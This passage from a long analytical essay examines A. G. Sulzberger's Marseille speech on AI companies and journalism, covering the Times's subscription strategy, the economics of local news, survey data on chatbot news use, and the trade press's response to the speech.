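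Sulzberger says there is "nothing inherently bad about AI technology" and blames the companies' actions. That distinction is enough to defend the lawsuits, because buying a company's product doesn't give it permission to copy the buyer's work, just as paying Amazon for web hosting wouldn't let Amazon republish the Times. Companies often trade with firms they are suing, as Apple did when it kept buying chips from Samsung while the two fought over patents.

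His answer is weaker as a moral defence. He called the taking of intellectual property the "original sin" behind AI products. If he is right, the models that sort documents for the Times owe some of their ability to the work of novelists and small newspapers that nobody paid, and the Times benefits as a customer. To use Sulzberger's power-line comparison, someone who knowingly buys goods from a factory running on stolen electricity can't justify the purchase by saying electricity is harmless.

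A better defence of the Times's use of AI is that a boycott would probably deprive it of tools that help it investigate powerful people, while the lost revenue would barely affect OpenAI. Switching suppliers wouldn't solve the problem either, since the leading models all learned from large amounts of unlicensed text. A publisher could still favour AI companies that pay for news, which would give the others a small reason to do the same.

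The Times's use of AI could also help the defendants' fair use argument. Sorting 10,000 names serves a different purpose from reading a newspaper, which supports their claim that models serve new purposes. OpenAI asked for evidence about the Times's use of other companies' AI tools, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang denied the request in November 2024. She compared OpenAI to a video game maker that is sued for copying and asks about the gaming habits of the copyright owner's employees. The Times's own tools would do little to support a fair use defense of retrieval.

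Dependence on one supplier may be a bigger problem for publishers than inconsistency. Cheatsheet lets reporters choose between models, so the Times can drop one company without losing the tool. A smaller publisher that builds its whole newsroom system around one AI company's products would find it harder to sue that company or refuse its licensing offer.

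## Can publishers hold readers without the platforms?

Sulzberger's last three steps, "Be a destination first", "Focus on original reporting" and "Explain why journalism matters", form one strategy for getting readers to come to a publisher directly. The strategy has worked very well for the Times, and some much smaller publishers have also built loyal paying audiences. But it is better at keeping readers than at finding them, and most people don't pay for news. Local papers will find it hardest to copy the Times because they have so few potential subscribers.

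### What a direct reader is worth

Direct readers type in a publisher's address, open its app or follow a link in its newsletter, so they reach the article before a search engine or chatbot can answer their question. Once they give the publisher an email address, the publisher can reach them again for almost nothing.

Readers are worth much more to a publisher if they subscribe. The Times earned $421.3 million from digital-only subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, according to *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026). That is about $10.60 a month per subscriber. A site that earns 3 cents in advertising from each visit would need roughly 350 visits to earn $10.60.

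A publisher still has to find those subscribers, and Sulzberger accepts that it will usually meet them on a technology platform. Suppose a local site gains 90 subscribers a month, half of them through Google, and loses 3% of its subscribers each month. Its total settles at 3,000, where it loses 90 a month, as many as it gains. If Google sends a third fewer people and sign-ups through Google fall in proportion, the site gains only 75 a month and shrinks towards 2,500. It can get back to 3,000 by cutting its monthly loss rate to 2.5%. If Google sent nobody, the site would have to cut that rate to 1.5%, which is much harder.

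Habit seems to matter most for keeping subscribers. In 2019 researchers at Northwestern University's Medill journalism school analysed reader data from the Chicago Tribune, the Indianapolis Star and the San Francisco Chronicle. They found that how often subscribers visited was a better predictor of whether they would stay than how many stories they read or how long they spent reading. People who already like a newspaper probably visit more often and are also more likely to stay, so this doesn't prove that frequent visits keep them subscribed. But it suggests that a useful daily newsletter may do more for a publisher than an occasional article read by a million people who aren't regular readers.

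Publishers still rely on technology companies to reach readers through direct channels. Apple and Google control the main app stores, and many newsletters arrive in Gmail. In December 2024 iPhone users who had chosen to get news directly from the BBC saw an Apple AI summary of its notifications with the false news that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the next month.

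### How the Times became a destination

In 2005 the Times started charging $49.95 a year for its columnists and archive, according to the Reuters Institute's 2024 interview *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*. The project attracted 227,000 paying readers and brought in $10 million a year, but the Times closed it in 2007 because search engines were sending more readers and advertising seemed safer.

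In 2011, after the financial crisis had forced it to borrow $250 million, the Times introduced a paywall that let casual visitors read some articles free. McKinsey, its consultant, thought the paywall would attract 650,000 digital subscribers at most. Owen (2026) reported in *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers* that the Times had 13.22 million digital-only subscribers, about 20 times McKinsey's maximum, and 540,000 print subscribers at the end of September 2026.

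The Times sells its news in a bundle with games, recipes, product reviews and sports coverage. At the end of 2023, almost half of its digital subscribers paid for the whole bundle or for more than one product. Sulzberger told the Reuters Institute that the bundle resembles what newspapers used to be, when people relied on them for sports scores, television listings and the weather. A crossword or a recipe gives subscribers a reason to open the app on days when they don't want to read the news.

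Sulzberger also thinks the Times benefited from good timing. He gives Netflix and Spotify, which had spent years getting people used to paying for online services, more credit for its growth than Donald Trump's election in 2016, which many people see as the cause. If he is right, a publisher starting now benefits from customers who are used to subscriptions, but it also has to compete with the subscriptions they already have.

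The company added 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, and its net income rose 19.2% to $97.4 million. It wants 15 million subscribers by the end of 2027, which requires adding about 250,000 each quarter. It has beaten that pace in five of the last six quarters, based on Owen's figure and earlier ones in PPC Land.

The New York Times's digital subscription revenue is growing more slowly, though. Its shares fell 7.5% in August after the company warned of a third-quarter slowdown, according to Katz (2026), in *New York Times Down 7.5% After Warning Subscription Revenue Will Slow*. Growth then fell from 16.4% in the second quarter to 14.6% in the third, which is still fast for a newspaper.

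These figures are a poor measure of subscribers' loyalty, because they count someone paying a dollar a week for a trial the same as someone who has paid full price for ten years. The Times doesn't disclose how many subscribers leave each product or how many still pay an introductory price, as Subscription Insider pointed out in *NY Times Adds 280,000 Digital-Only Subscribers as Gains Slow*.

Parts of the bundle are also exposed to AI. Wirecutter, the product review site, is losing search traffic and looking for income beyond its commissions from shops. Those commissions still rose in the third quarter. Recipes may be vulnerable too, because copyright doesn't protect a list of ingredients and a chatbot can suggest a dinner from what's in the fridge. One investor asked whether subscribers would use AI agents to negotiate their subscription price. Kopit Levien, the chief executive, replied that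 the company wasn't seeing any effect and could block particular tools.

Subscriptions have also helped the Times afford the defence steps. The Times has spent $36.7 million on AI lawsuits since 2024, Owen reports, and its digital subscribers now pay it that much in about eight days.

### Publishers without the Times's scale

The biggest obstacle for smaller publishers is their lack of scale. In the 2024 interview, Sulzberger said that economies of scale would support national news organisations in the United States, but that local media "doesn't get to benefit" from them.

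Suppose the local newspaper with 3,000 subscribers charges $8 a month. It collects $288,000 a year, enough for perhaps three or four journalists. Its investigation into the county's uninspected bridges costs $50,000, or almost $17 per subscriber. If the Times spent the same amount on an investigation, the cost would be less than half a cent per subscriber. The local paper can't lower its cost per subscriber by finding readers elsewhere, because few people outside the county care about its bridges.

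Few people seem to want to pay for local news, or even to read it free. In a 2024 Pew Research Center report, only 15% of American adults said they had paid for local news or donated to a local news outlet in the past year. The political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Tori Gorton offered free online newspaper subscriptions to 2,529 people in Pennsylvania, and only 44, under 2%, accepted. This suggests that price isn't the only thing stopping people, although some who were interested in local news may have ignored the offer because it was unsolicited.

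The market for news subscriptions is also concentrated. Sulzberger guessed in 2024 that Americans had 30 million to 40 million news subscriptions, compared with 150 million to 200 million newspaper and magazine subscriptions at the peak of print. The Times had almost 10 million subscriptions at the time, so it may have held a quarter or more of the total. That estimate is a little high, because some of its subscribers live abroad and others pay only for games.

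Some small publishers have succeeded anyway. Zetland, a Danish digital magazine, has more than 40,000 paying members. An American publisher would need over two million subscribers to reach the same share of its country's population. Zetland publishes only a few articles a day, and its journalists record them as audio, so members can finish an edition on the way to work. The Mill, which began as an email newsletter in Manchester in 2020, has opened sister titles in five other British cities.

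These publishers chose from the start to reach readers directly, and they have small newsrooms to pay for. A regional daily with a printing plant and 80 journalists can't simply copy them, because it might have to cut most of its staff before newsletter revenue could cover the paper's costs.

Smaller publishers can also gain scale by working together. Amedia, which owns about 100 local newspapers in Norway, sells a subscription called +Alt that covers all of them. A reader who moves from Bergen to Oslo can keep the same subscription, and the papers share the cost of the technology. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 *Digital News Report*, an annual survey of news audiences, 42% of Norwegians had paid for online news in the past year, compared with 20% of Americans. Norwegians were already in the habit of reading newspapers before the internet, and the state subsidises the press, so Amedia's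 success may be hard to repeat elsewhere. But a bundle of local papers seems more realistic for most regional publishers than the Times's bundle, because they wouldn't have to buy a sports site or develop a popular word game.

A publisher can also ask for money without a paywall. The Guardian keeps its articles free and asks readers to contribute, and its digital readers now pay it more than £100 million a year. This suits publishers whose readers want others to be able to read the work too. Having no paywall also leaves the articles open to scrapers, so The Guardian depends more than the Times does on other ways to block them.

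### Does original reporting have "its own gravity"?

Sulzberger wants journalism "so distinctive it has its own gravity", meaning that people will seek it out without an algorithm's help. Routine stories aren't distinctive enough for that, since a chatbot can get the time of a football match from any of 30 sites.

Exclusive stories are a harder test, because an AI product can summarise one within minutes. News outlets were already copying each other's stories quickly long before ChatGPT. The economists Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud studied everything that French news organisations published online in 2013, using software to trace which outlet reported each story first and which copied it. Other outlets reproduced a quarter of the stories in under four minutes. Outlets that produced original material still tended to get more readers, which partly offset their losses from copying.

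That supports Sulzberger, but the readers in the study could see which website they were visiting and learn over time which ones broke stories. Someone who asks a chatbot about the bridges may never see the local newspaper's name. If AI answers omit or bury the source, good reporting could do less for a publisher's reputation even as more people learn from it. The demands for citations and links therefore matter to this part of his strategy too.

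Four journalists founded the technology news site 404 Media in 2023. Within months, AI-run websites were rewriting its articles and sometimes ranking above it in Google's results. In January 2024, 404 Media began requiring an email address to read most articles. This made automated copying harder and gave the site a way to contact its readers directly. It probably also put off some people who would otherwise have read and shared its articles.

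A chatbot can list the 14 bridges in the bridges story, but it can't call the county engineer the next morning or persuade a nervous inspector to hand over another document. The newspaper will probably have the next part first, so people who care about the story have a reason to return. A one-off revelation gives readers much less reason to come back, since a summary may be all that most of them want.

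Readers may also want to see the evidence. If the newspaper publishes the missing inspection forms and explains how it checked them, a school bus driver deciding whether to cross one of the bridges has a reason to open the article. An AI answer could quote the same forms, but the newspaper's editors are responsible for the story and will correct it if it is wrong.

Voice and community are harder to measure. Readers may follow a columnist or podcast host as much for their company as for information, and a summary of a funny column usually loses the humour. A local paper can hold a public meeting about the bridges, where residents question the engineer and meet the reporter. A chatbot could summarise the meeting, but the residents would still have a relationship with the paper. But AI products can also write in an engaging voice, and some people already enjoy talking to them, so publishers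 shouldn't assume that personality will keep readers.

The Audiencers advised publishers to track how much of their content AI can't easily copy or summarise. A newsroom could test 100 recent articles by asking a chatbot the question each one answers, then asking a few readers whether they would still want the article after seeing the chatbot's answer. It should then check which articles people read before subscribing. If, say, readers still want 40 of the articles and those 40 bring in most of the new subscribers, editors have a good reason to move reporters to that kind of work. Editors should be slower to cut routine items, such as match times and restaurant openings, if those bring in more subscribers.

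The Times's success is weaker evidence for gravity than it looks. Branko Brkic, a former editor of South Africa's Daily Maverick, writes in The Nerve that the newsroom's core team grew from about 1,400 journalists to more than 2,300 under Sulzberger. But the company added games, recipes and sports over the same period, and it doesn't disclose how many people subscribe mainly for news. Investment in reporting may have attracted the subscribers, or subscribers who came for Wordle may have paid for the reporting. Both are probably partly true, but a publisher that can afford only the reporting needs to know how many subscribers it would attract by itself.

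Much of the value of an investigation also goes to people who never pay for it. The economist James Hamilton studied a newspaper series that led North Carolina to reform its failing probation system. He estimated that each dollar the paper spent on the series produced $287 in public benefits during the first year of the reforms, mostly because people on probation committed fewer murders. The people whose lives the reforms saved had no particular reason to subscribe, so even a distinctive investigation that greatly benefits the public can lose money.

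### Where people go for news and to check it

If people distrust AI answers, they have a reason to visit a publisher they trust. Sulzberger cited the *Digital News Report* to support this point, telling delegates that people checking something doubtful prefer "a news source I trust" and rank AI chatbots last.

He described the ranking correctly. In the 2025 edition, 38% said they would go to a trusted news source and 9% to an AI chatbot. GIJN, a network of investigative newsrooms, reported that fact-checking websites came fourth at 25%, and Press Gazette reported that 14% would use social media.

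The survey result is less reassuring for publishers than Sulzberger made it sound. Most people didn't choose a trusted news source, even though they could pick more than one option. Chatbots may have come last partly because only 7% of people were using them for news each week in 2025. The survey also measures what people say they would do, and most of us probably check fewer claims than we think.

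Sulzberger warned that AI products would replace many people's direct relationships with news organisations, and said this was happening far faster than most people imagine. By 2026 the share of people using chatbots for news each week had risen from 7% to 10%, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. That is fast growth, but nine in ten people still don't get news from a chatbot in a typical week. These figures may miss many people who read Google's AI Overviews, since they don't have to choose an AI product to see one.

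Only 4% of people say they regularly click through from chatbots to the original source. This appears to be a share of everyone surveyed, including those who never use a chatbot for news. If all of the 4% are among the 10% who get news from chatbots each week, two in five of those weekly users click through regularly, which would be far better for publishers than the 4% suggests. But people tend to overestimate how often they click, and TollBit's data on actual visits is much bleaker.

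Among people who actively use AI for news, 44% trust the news it gives them. The rest of the public probably trusts it less, since these people chose to use it. More than half of these users don't say they trust AI news, but they may value speed and convenience enough to accept some errors. If so, warnings about accuracy won't bring them back to publishers.

Sulzberger also said that two-thirds of Americans are highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information. This matches an August 2024 Pew survey, in which 66% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, 70% were equally concerned. In a 2025 Pew survey, only 9% of Americans said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, and about three-quarters said they never did.

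Worry about AI doesn't necessarily make people trust journalists. In September 2025, 28% of Americans told Gallup they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, the lowest figure it had recorded. Some people who worry about AI errors worry just as much about newspapers. A publisher that wants to be the reliable alternative, as Sulzberger suggests, will have to show people why they should believe its work.

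### Campaigns aimed at the public

Sulzberger argues that AI companies have "giant megaphones" and that publishers need to make their own case. Publishers had started doing so before his speech, but mostly to complain about AI companies. In April 2025, hundreds of American publications ran advertisements for the News/Media Alliance's "Support Responsible AI" campaign, with slogans such as "Stop AI Theft", and asked readers to tell Congress that technology companies should pay for the work they use. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, WAN-IFRA and other groups launched "Facts In: Facts Out", a campaign calling on AI companies to stop distorting news.

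Other campaigns try to explain journalism. On World News Day, each 28 September, newsrooms in many countries publish articles about why their work matters. Brkic's Project Kontinuum helps organise the event. In April 2026 Montana Free Press, a non-profit newsroom, led the first Local News Day, which encouraged Americans to find and support the newsrooms near them.

The two messages need to reach different audiences. Publishers can win a campaign against AI companies by persuading a few hundred legislators, and angry letters from existing readers may be enough for that. To win new readers, publishers have to reach people who don't read newspapers, and newspaper advertisements are a poor way to do that.

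Publishers can correct a common misunderstanding about their finances. In Pew's 2024 report on local news, 63% of Americans thought their local news outlets were doing well financially. People who believe that have little reason to donate or subscribe out of concern for an outlet's survival.

There is little evidence that campaigns change anyone's behaviour. The number of newsrooms taking part doesn't show whether anyone outside the industry changed their mind. No one can separate the effect of Britain's Make It Fair front pages from that of other pressure on the government.

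The Guardian's appeals are better evidence that explaining can work. It puts them below its articles, where people have just read something they may value, and it can count how many then give money. Any publisher can test this properly by showing a random half of its visitors an explanation of how it reported a story, then comparing newsletter sign-ups between the two halves. For the bridges story, the publisher might explain that one reporter spent three months requesting inspection records, and that the county closed two bridges afterwards. That seems more likely to persuade a resident than a general statement that democracy needs journalism.

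### Strong brands and young readers

In The Nerve, Brkic praised Sulzberger's speech but raised the main objection to this strategy. He expects the world's major news brands to survive, and some to thrive, but in "serious and dangerous isolation" as smaller organisations disappear. People type a publisher's address only if they already know its name, so famous publishers gain most when search and social media send fewer readers.

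Chartbeat's figures fit this, since small publishers lost the most page views from Google. The Times can also advertise, buy other companies and wait years for a new product to pay off. A site that needs next month's advertising money to pay its reporters can't easily give up clickbait now to have loyal readers in 2029. It could move reporters off clickbait one at a time and track its income, but it would still need enough money to survive the change.

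Sulzberger's advice still makes sense for small publishers, because their alternatives are worse. A site that depends on search traffic and rewritten stories competes with AI products at what those products do best. A small publisher may well fail to get enough readers to visit it directly, but without them it has little chance of surviving. The objection does show that his strategy won't preserve most local reporting without other income, such as donations or public subsidies, neither of which he proposed in Marseille.

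Younger people may be a bigger problem, even for the Times. Across the countries in the *Digital News Report*, the share of people who mainly start with a news site or app fell from 32% in 2018 to 22% in 2023. In 2025, 15% of people under 25 used a chatbot for news each week, about twice the share for all ages. Younger people were also more likely to use social media, including other users' comments, or a chatbot to check doubtful claims. The report called this a "flatter" pattern of trust, in which people don't automatically treat a newspaper as more authoritative than other sources.

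In the same survey, the Reuters Institute reported that all generations still value trusted brands with a record of accuracy, even if they use them less than they once did. Young adults have long followed the news less than their parents, and many started following it when they bought a home or had children. If that pattern holds, some of today's 22-year-olds will become subscribers in their thirties.

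But earlier generations often grew up with a newspaper at home and had few other ways to find out what the council was doing. Someone who has asked a chatbot such questions since school may keep asking it. Nobody will know for years which of these is right, because the first people to grow up with ChatGPT are only now becoming adults.

The Times is trying to reach younger people on the platforms they already use. Kopit Levien told investors in November that the company has "really big ambitions in video", including short clips by its reporters and a series with its fashion critic, Vanessa Friedman. She called this a long bet that the Times can find new audiences and engage its existing ones more. Much of that audience will first see the clips on platforms owned by Google, Meta or TikTok, so the Times will have to persuade viewers to leave those platforms for the Times.

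## How did publishers and press commentators respond?

Publishers applauded Sulzberger's speech, and the trade press reported it warmly without checking much of it. The most useful criticism came from two supporters. One said he needed a plan that thousands of newsrooms could join, and the other complained that hardly anyone had covered the speech. No AI company or well-known copyright sceptic appears to have answered it directly, though both groups had disputed parts of his argument elsewhere.

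### In the hall

AFP's reporter heard loud applause for Sulzberger's speech. Twipe's *From Marseille with Conviction* (2026), by a delegate whose company sells technology to news publishers, praised a "bold and unusually candid keynote" and described the mood as far from resigned. Sulzberger could expect applause from this audience, because he had just told a room full of publishers that some of the world's richest companies were stealing from them.

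In The Nerve, former Daily Maverick editor Branko Brkic described the "stony faces" of media executives aligned with the technology industry, and said there were too many to count. He didn't name them or report what they thought. The organisers had invited publishers with different approaches to AI companies. GXpress' *Congress*, a preview of the event, listed Louis Dreyfus of Le Monde, which has several AI deals, and Almar Latour of Dow Jones, which is suing Perplexity.

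Ladina Heimgartner, the president of WAN-IFRA and chief executive of Ringier Media Switzerland, stated the publishers' complaint more briefly than Sulzberger did. She argued that no ecosystem works when machines sell facts and the only people left unpaid are those who funded the reporting, The Media Leader reported. For example, if a newspaper spends three months finding out which of a county's bridges have not been inspected and a chatbot then lists them, the chipmaker, the power company and the engineers are all paid, but the newspaper earns nothing unless it has a deal with the AI company.

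That is a good economic argument, but copyright doesn't cover facts. In 1918 the Supreme Court stopped a rival agency from selling the Associated Press's fresh news as its own, but later rulings left very little of that protection. Publishers who want payment for the facts themselves would need contracts or a new law, and Sulzberger's four requests to legislators don't clearly include such a law.

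Heimgartner also cited figures from the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, which rates conditions for journalists as "difficult" or "very serious" in 52.2% of countries. Less than 1% of people live in a country where the group considers press freedom good, down from 20% in 2002. This limits where Sulzberger's third step can work, since a publisher whose government jails reporters can hardly count on its legislators for help.

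Catherine Pégard, France's culture minister, was less keen on lawsuits than Sulzberger, saying that "dialogue that respects copyright will always be preferable to litigation". French publishers are in a better position to negotiate because they have a separate legal right to payment when online platforms reuse their articles, and the competition authority has ordered Google and Meta to negotiate. The Times has no such right in the United States. Brkic says it tried private talks with OpenAI before suing, but they failed. OpenAI gave a different account in January 2024, saying the talks had seemed constructive until the Times sued.

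Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced that a new EU programme, Agora-EU, would give the news media structural support for the first time, with an estimated budget of €3.2 billion and a planned start in January 2028. She also said that 87% of Europeans use news media every week but 66% pay nothing for news. These speakers presumably prepared their remarks in advance, so the remarks are better evidence of the positions of WAN-IFRA and European governments than of what the speakers thought of Sulzberger's speech.

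### Which steps the trade press stressed

Most reports gave more space to the accusation of theft than to the advice, and more to the defence steps than to the resilience steps.

In Press Gazette, a British trade publication, Tobitt led with the warning of an AI "tsunami" and the $20 million the Times had spent on lawsuits. She set out all four defence steps and three of the resilience steps. She did not list "Be a destination first" separately, but she quoted a line about being a destination alongside the advice on original reporting. She also noted that the Times had signed a deal with Amazon.

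The Media Leader put the "Napster moment" in its headline and summarised the defence steps, but left out the resilience steps. The Audiencers listed all eight steps and called Sulzberger's comparison between data and the other ingredients of AI his "most effective passage".

The Audiencers also gave advice relevant to Sulzberger's fifth step, telling newsrooms not to assume that AI tools were the answer until they knew how staff time was divided between production and the work before and after publication. If a reporter spends 30 hours a week finding and interviewing people and two hours writing summaries, a tool that halves the time for summaries saves one hour a week.

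GXpress' *Power without responsibility* (2026) opened with a joke about Sulzberger being "behind the Times", then quoted his accusations. James Evelegh, a columnist for the British magazine InPublishing, called the speech excellent and emphasised the first step, standing up for rights. Only four of the 15 quotations he picked out came from the playbook's eight steps, and the others mostly described the harm that AI companies do.

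AFP's report didn't include any of the eight steps. That was reasonable for a news agency, because general readers are interested in an accusation of theft but not in advice about newsroom standards. As a result, many publishers who only read about the speech knew what Sulzberger was angry about but not what he wanted them to do.

Tobitt, Evelegh and The Media Leader repeated Sulzberger's figures without questioning them. Evelegh included the unsourced claim about America's top political donor, and The Media Leader included the tenfold drop in Google clicks. The Media Leader also exaggerated Sulzberger's claim that the Times was the biggest proprietary source in "a major dataset" used to train many models, reporting instead that it was the most-used source in the training datasets of numerous models. Errors like this matter because publishers are likely to take their talking points from trade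 coverage.

### Reprints and endorsements

The Reuters Institute republished the whole speech with a short, neutral introduction. The next day its newsletter, edited by Suárez, called the speech remarkable because a prominent publisher was calling for a fight when news publishers had signed far more deals with AI companies than they had filed lawsuits. That comment was about how much Sulzberger stood out and did not imply agreement with the steps he proposed.

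The institute had another reason to take an interest, because Sulzberger relied on its research about publishers' expectations and readers' trust. The same newsletter recommended an essay by Shuwei Fang that encouraged publishers to rethink their businesses and drop familiar assumptions.

MediaPost's *'NYT's' Sulzberger Warns AI Giants Are Harming Journalism* (2026) credited the transcript of the speech to Reuters, apparently meaning the Reuters Institute, a university research centre. Readers can easily mistake republication for endorsement, and support from Reuters, a news agency with its own AI licensing business, would have meant something quite different from a research centre's decision to publish the text.

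The journal Le Grand Continent published the speech in French on the day Sulzberger gave it, under a title meaning "How to save journalism in the age of AI". Al Khabar's *قراءة في خطاب لو غراند كونتينان عن الذكاء الاصطناعي والصحافة* (2026) is a Moroccan analysis based on that version. InPublishing got the Times's permission to print the text in its July/August issue.

Evelegh clearly supported the speech, and so did the American illustrator Steve Brodner, who reprinted it in his newsletter. In *The Speech We Have Needed*, Brodner called Sulzberger the first "news mogul" to drop the usual hedging about AI. Sulzberger wasn't quite the first, since News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, had accused Perplexity of abusing intellectual property in October 2024, when two of News Corp's subsidiaries sued it. Sulzberger also hedged more than Brodner suggests, saying that AI could do a great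 deal of good and that licensing deals were reasonable.

### Support from Argentina

Fernán Saguier, who runs the Argentine newspaper La Nación, took up the case in a column from Marseille, *Mensaje a la IA* (Saguier, 2026). He asked in the headline how long the plagiarism ("plagio") would go on. He began by asking God's forgiveness for comparing editors with Pope Leo XIV, who had just devoted his first encyclical to AI. He wrote that editors and the Pope were losing sleep over the same thing.

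Sulzberger spoke of theft, which differs from plagiarism in a way that matters in practice. Plagiarism means presenting someone else's work as your own, so an AI company could answer that charge by naming La Nación and linking to it. The newspaper might still lose visits to its site and receive no payment. If publishers campaign mainly against plagiarism, they may gain little beyond better citations.

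Perfil, another Argentine publication, ran *Inteligencia artificial, periodismo y el futuro incierto del espacio público* (2026) on 25 June, using a Spanish version of the speech's title and Sulzberger's photograph. Its summary acknowledged that AI companies could bring enormous benefits, but said their progress must not endanger news, knowledge and creative work. In October, Fontevecchia (2026) described a revolt by journalists against scraping in *La revuelta de los periodistas contra el ‘scraping’ con IA*, written from Buenos Aires for Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion columns to newspapers worldwide.

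Publishers outside the United States have good reason to welcome the Times as a well-funded ally, since an American ruling on AI answers would affect products their readers use. But Argentine publishers can't rely on that ruling in Argentine courts, and they have to persuade their own legislators.

### Brkic's call for a plan

Brkic, who had been to many such conferences, wrote in The Nerve that this speech was the first to leave him feeling "that a real war is coming and that we actually stand a chance". He wrote that the Times first complained to OpenAI privately, then sued when the company dismissed its complaint. After thirty months and $20 million, the Times still had no ruling that other publishers could use, and Brkic pointed out that a court victory would not help a news organisation that had already closed.

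He hoped that Marseille was the moment when Sulzberger and publishers like him gave up on working with the technology companies. He called the hope of peaceful coexistence "a fool's bargain". He blamed media leaders who had believed they would be all right as long as their own companies got a few cents from the technology industry, and said they had won individual victories while publishers as a whole were losing.

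Sulzberger didn't go that far, telling delegates that the technology giants aren't inherently bad and that the Times has a history of respectful partnerships with them. The Times's licence with Amazon is the kind of individual victory that Brkic criticises, but his column doesn't mention it. He says the speech widened the Times's dispute with OpenAI to the whole industry, but the Times was already suing Microsoft and Perplexity too.

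Sulzberger's argument for unity is more convincing, because it depends on the difference in size between publishers and AI companies. The Times earns as much in a year as Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns in three days. It has 13 million subscribers, about a third as many as Peacock, the smallest of the big television streaming services. Sulzberger made the Peacock comparison himself at a smaller meeting earlier the same day. If the most successful newspaper company is so much smaller than its opponents, a newsroom of ten people can't expect to get its way alone.

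Brkic was glad that Sulzberger had spoken about the closure of smaller titles and called for a united response. But he wanted Sulzberger to produce a "meaningful plan that thousands of battered newsrooms worldwide can sign up to". He wrote that if nobody acted on it, the Marseille address would remain "a very good speech".

That criticism is fair, because "Join together" tells publishers to support amicus briefs and be active in their trade associations but doesn't offer them anything new to join. The Times itself joined SPUR in October, as The Straits Times reported. This partly meets Brkic's request, since small publishers can join too. But SPUR writes technical standards, which are unlikely to bring in money soon enough for a newsroom that can't pay its reporters next month.

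### Did newsrooms ignore the speech?

In *Why Aren't Newsrooms Covering This AI Speech?*, published on 18 June, Hertsgaard (2026) complained that an extraordinary speech had received surprisingly little public reaction. Mark Hertsgaard is the environment correspondent of The Nation, an American magazine, and the executive director of Covering Climate Now, a collaboration between news organisations. He praised Le Monde, Variety and Press Gazette for writing about the speech, and The Seattle Times for publishing excerpts. He said The New York Times's own newsroom had not mentioned it, though the company's business side had issued the text as a press release.

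His explanation was that traditional newsrooms almost never report on themselves and don't report on their competitors. He found this especially odd because Sulzberger was addressing news executives with a commercial interest in his cause.

The speech got more coverage than Hertsgaard's list suggests. The Jamaica Observer and The Jakarta Post in Indonesia ran the same AFP report as New Vision in Uganda, all within about a day or two. Saguier's column appeared 11 days before Hertsgaard's. In Vietnam, Thanh Hà (2026) covered the speech in the newspaper Lao Động under the headline *Information is valuable, journalism is valuable*, which came from Sulzberger's closing lines.

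Much of this coverage was a single agency report that many newspapers could print at little cost. The coverage also doesn't show that the big American newsrooms paid attention, so Hertsgaard's complaint is more justified for those newsrooms than for the world's press as a whole.

His explanation is less convincing. The Times reported its own lawsuit in December 2023, and OpenAI said it learned about the case by reading the paper. Other news organisations also regularly cover the Times's profits, union dispute and lawsuits. A simpler explanation is that editors saw little news in the speech. The Times had been making the main accusation in court for more than two years, and the speech announced no new lawsuit or deal. Editors at the Times may also have worried that a story about their publisher attacking companies the paper was suing would look like part of his campaign.

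Hertsgaard's complaint is still relevant to the eighth step, "Explain why journalism matters". Trade magazines reach people who already believe in journalism and mostly work in it. If general news outlets consider it too self-interested to report on the industry's troubles, their readers will hear about those troubles mainly from advertisements and the AI companies.

Hertsgaard supported the speech partly because he thinks AI takes revenue from newspapers that would otherwise cover climate change. He named theft by AI companies as one reason for the loss of American journalists and newspapers that Sulzberger had described. But those losses occurred over two decades, mostly before ChatGPT existed.

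Covering Climate Now also distributed the column to other outlets. The New Republic ran the same text as *Big Tech Is a Thief and a Liar*, a headline that attributed the insult to Sulzberger. He accused the companies of theft and said their explanations for it kept shifting, but he didn't call them liars.

### Publishers and critics who see it differently

Nobody prominent seems to have published a point-by-point rebuttal of the speech. The nearest thing from a publisher came five months later. The Irish Times' *‘Easy scapegoat’ for news publishers to blame AI for low readership* (2026) reports that Dreyfus told the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon that AI was an "easy scapegoat" for publishers with low readership. He also said that ChatGPT had boosted Le Monde's subscriber count 13 times more than Google searches had.

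Dreyfus has a point about scapegoats, since AI explains only part of the fall in newspapers' traffic. His other claim depends on whether he was counting total subscribers. If he was, ChatGPT has become a better source of new readers for Le Monde than Google, and Sulzberger was too pessimistic about what a publisher with an AI deal can expect.

He more probably meant that a visitor from ChatGPT is 13 times as likely to subscribe. On the sites TollBit tracks, Google recently sent 678 visitors for every one from an AI application. At that ratio, Google would still bring in about 52 times as many subscribers. Le Monde probably gets a larger share of its visitors from AI applications, because its deal with OpenAI may give it more links, but other publishers can't assume they would get the same result.

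Sulzberger told delegates that intellectual property rights in America are "anchored in the Constitution and supported by centuries of precedent". Jarvis (2024), a journalism professor, had already disputed a similar claim made in the Times's lawsuit. In *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee*, he told senators that the first American copyright act, in 1790, covered only charts, maps and books.

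Jarvis is right about the history. In 1792 Congress let newspapers mail each other copies for free, and editors filled their pages with each other's stories. But copyright law has explicitly covered newspapers since 1909, so the early history gives an AI company little help in court. It is more relevant to what the law should be, because it shows that the press once grew with very little copyright. The comparison has a weakness, though, because a chatbot competes for the same readers as the newspapers it draws on. Editors in the 1790s copied from papers that could copy from them in return, and a reader in Boston had no easy way to get a Philadelphia paper's news unless a local paper reprinted it.

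Harvard's Nieman Lab doesn't appear to have published a reply either, but two essays in its predictions for 2027 take up the same questions as the resilience steps. Toff (2026), in *Artisanal, organic, all-natural news*, complained that too many people were still "fighting the last digital battles". Like Sulzberger, he backed original reporting, and he wanted publishers to make the human work behind it much more visible. His advice combines the seventh and eighth steps, but he was less sure than Sulzberger that they would make money. He asked whether anyone would buy expensive reporting while AI models can repeat it for free.

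In *Own the immaculate bit*, Karolian (2026) proposed a different business based on "immaculate bits", his term for the first digital records of things that happened in the world. He wants publishers to collect them in a constantly updated database, use it to improve their own sites, and sell access to companies that need reliable information.

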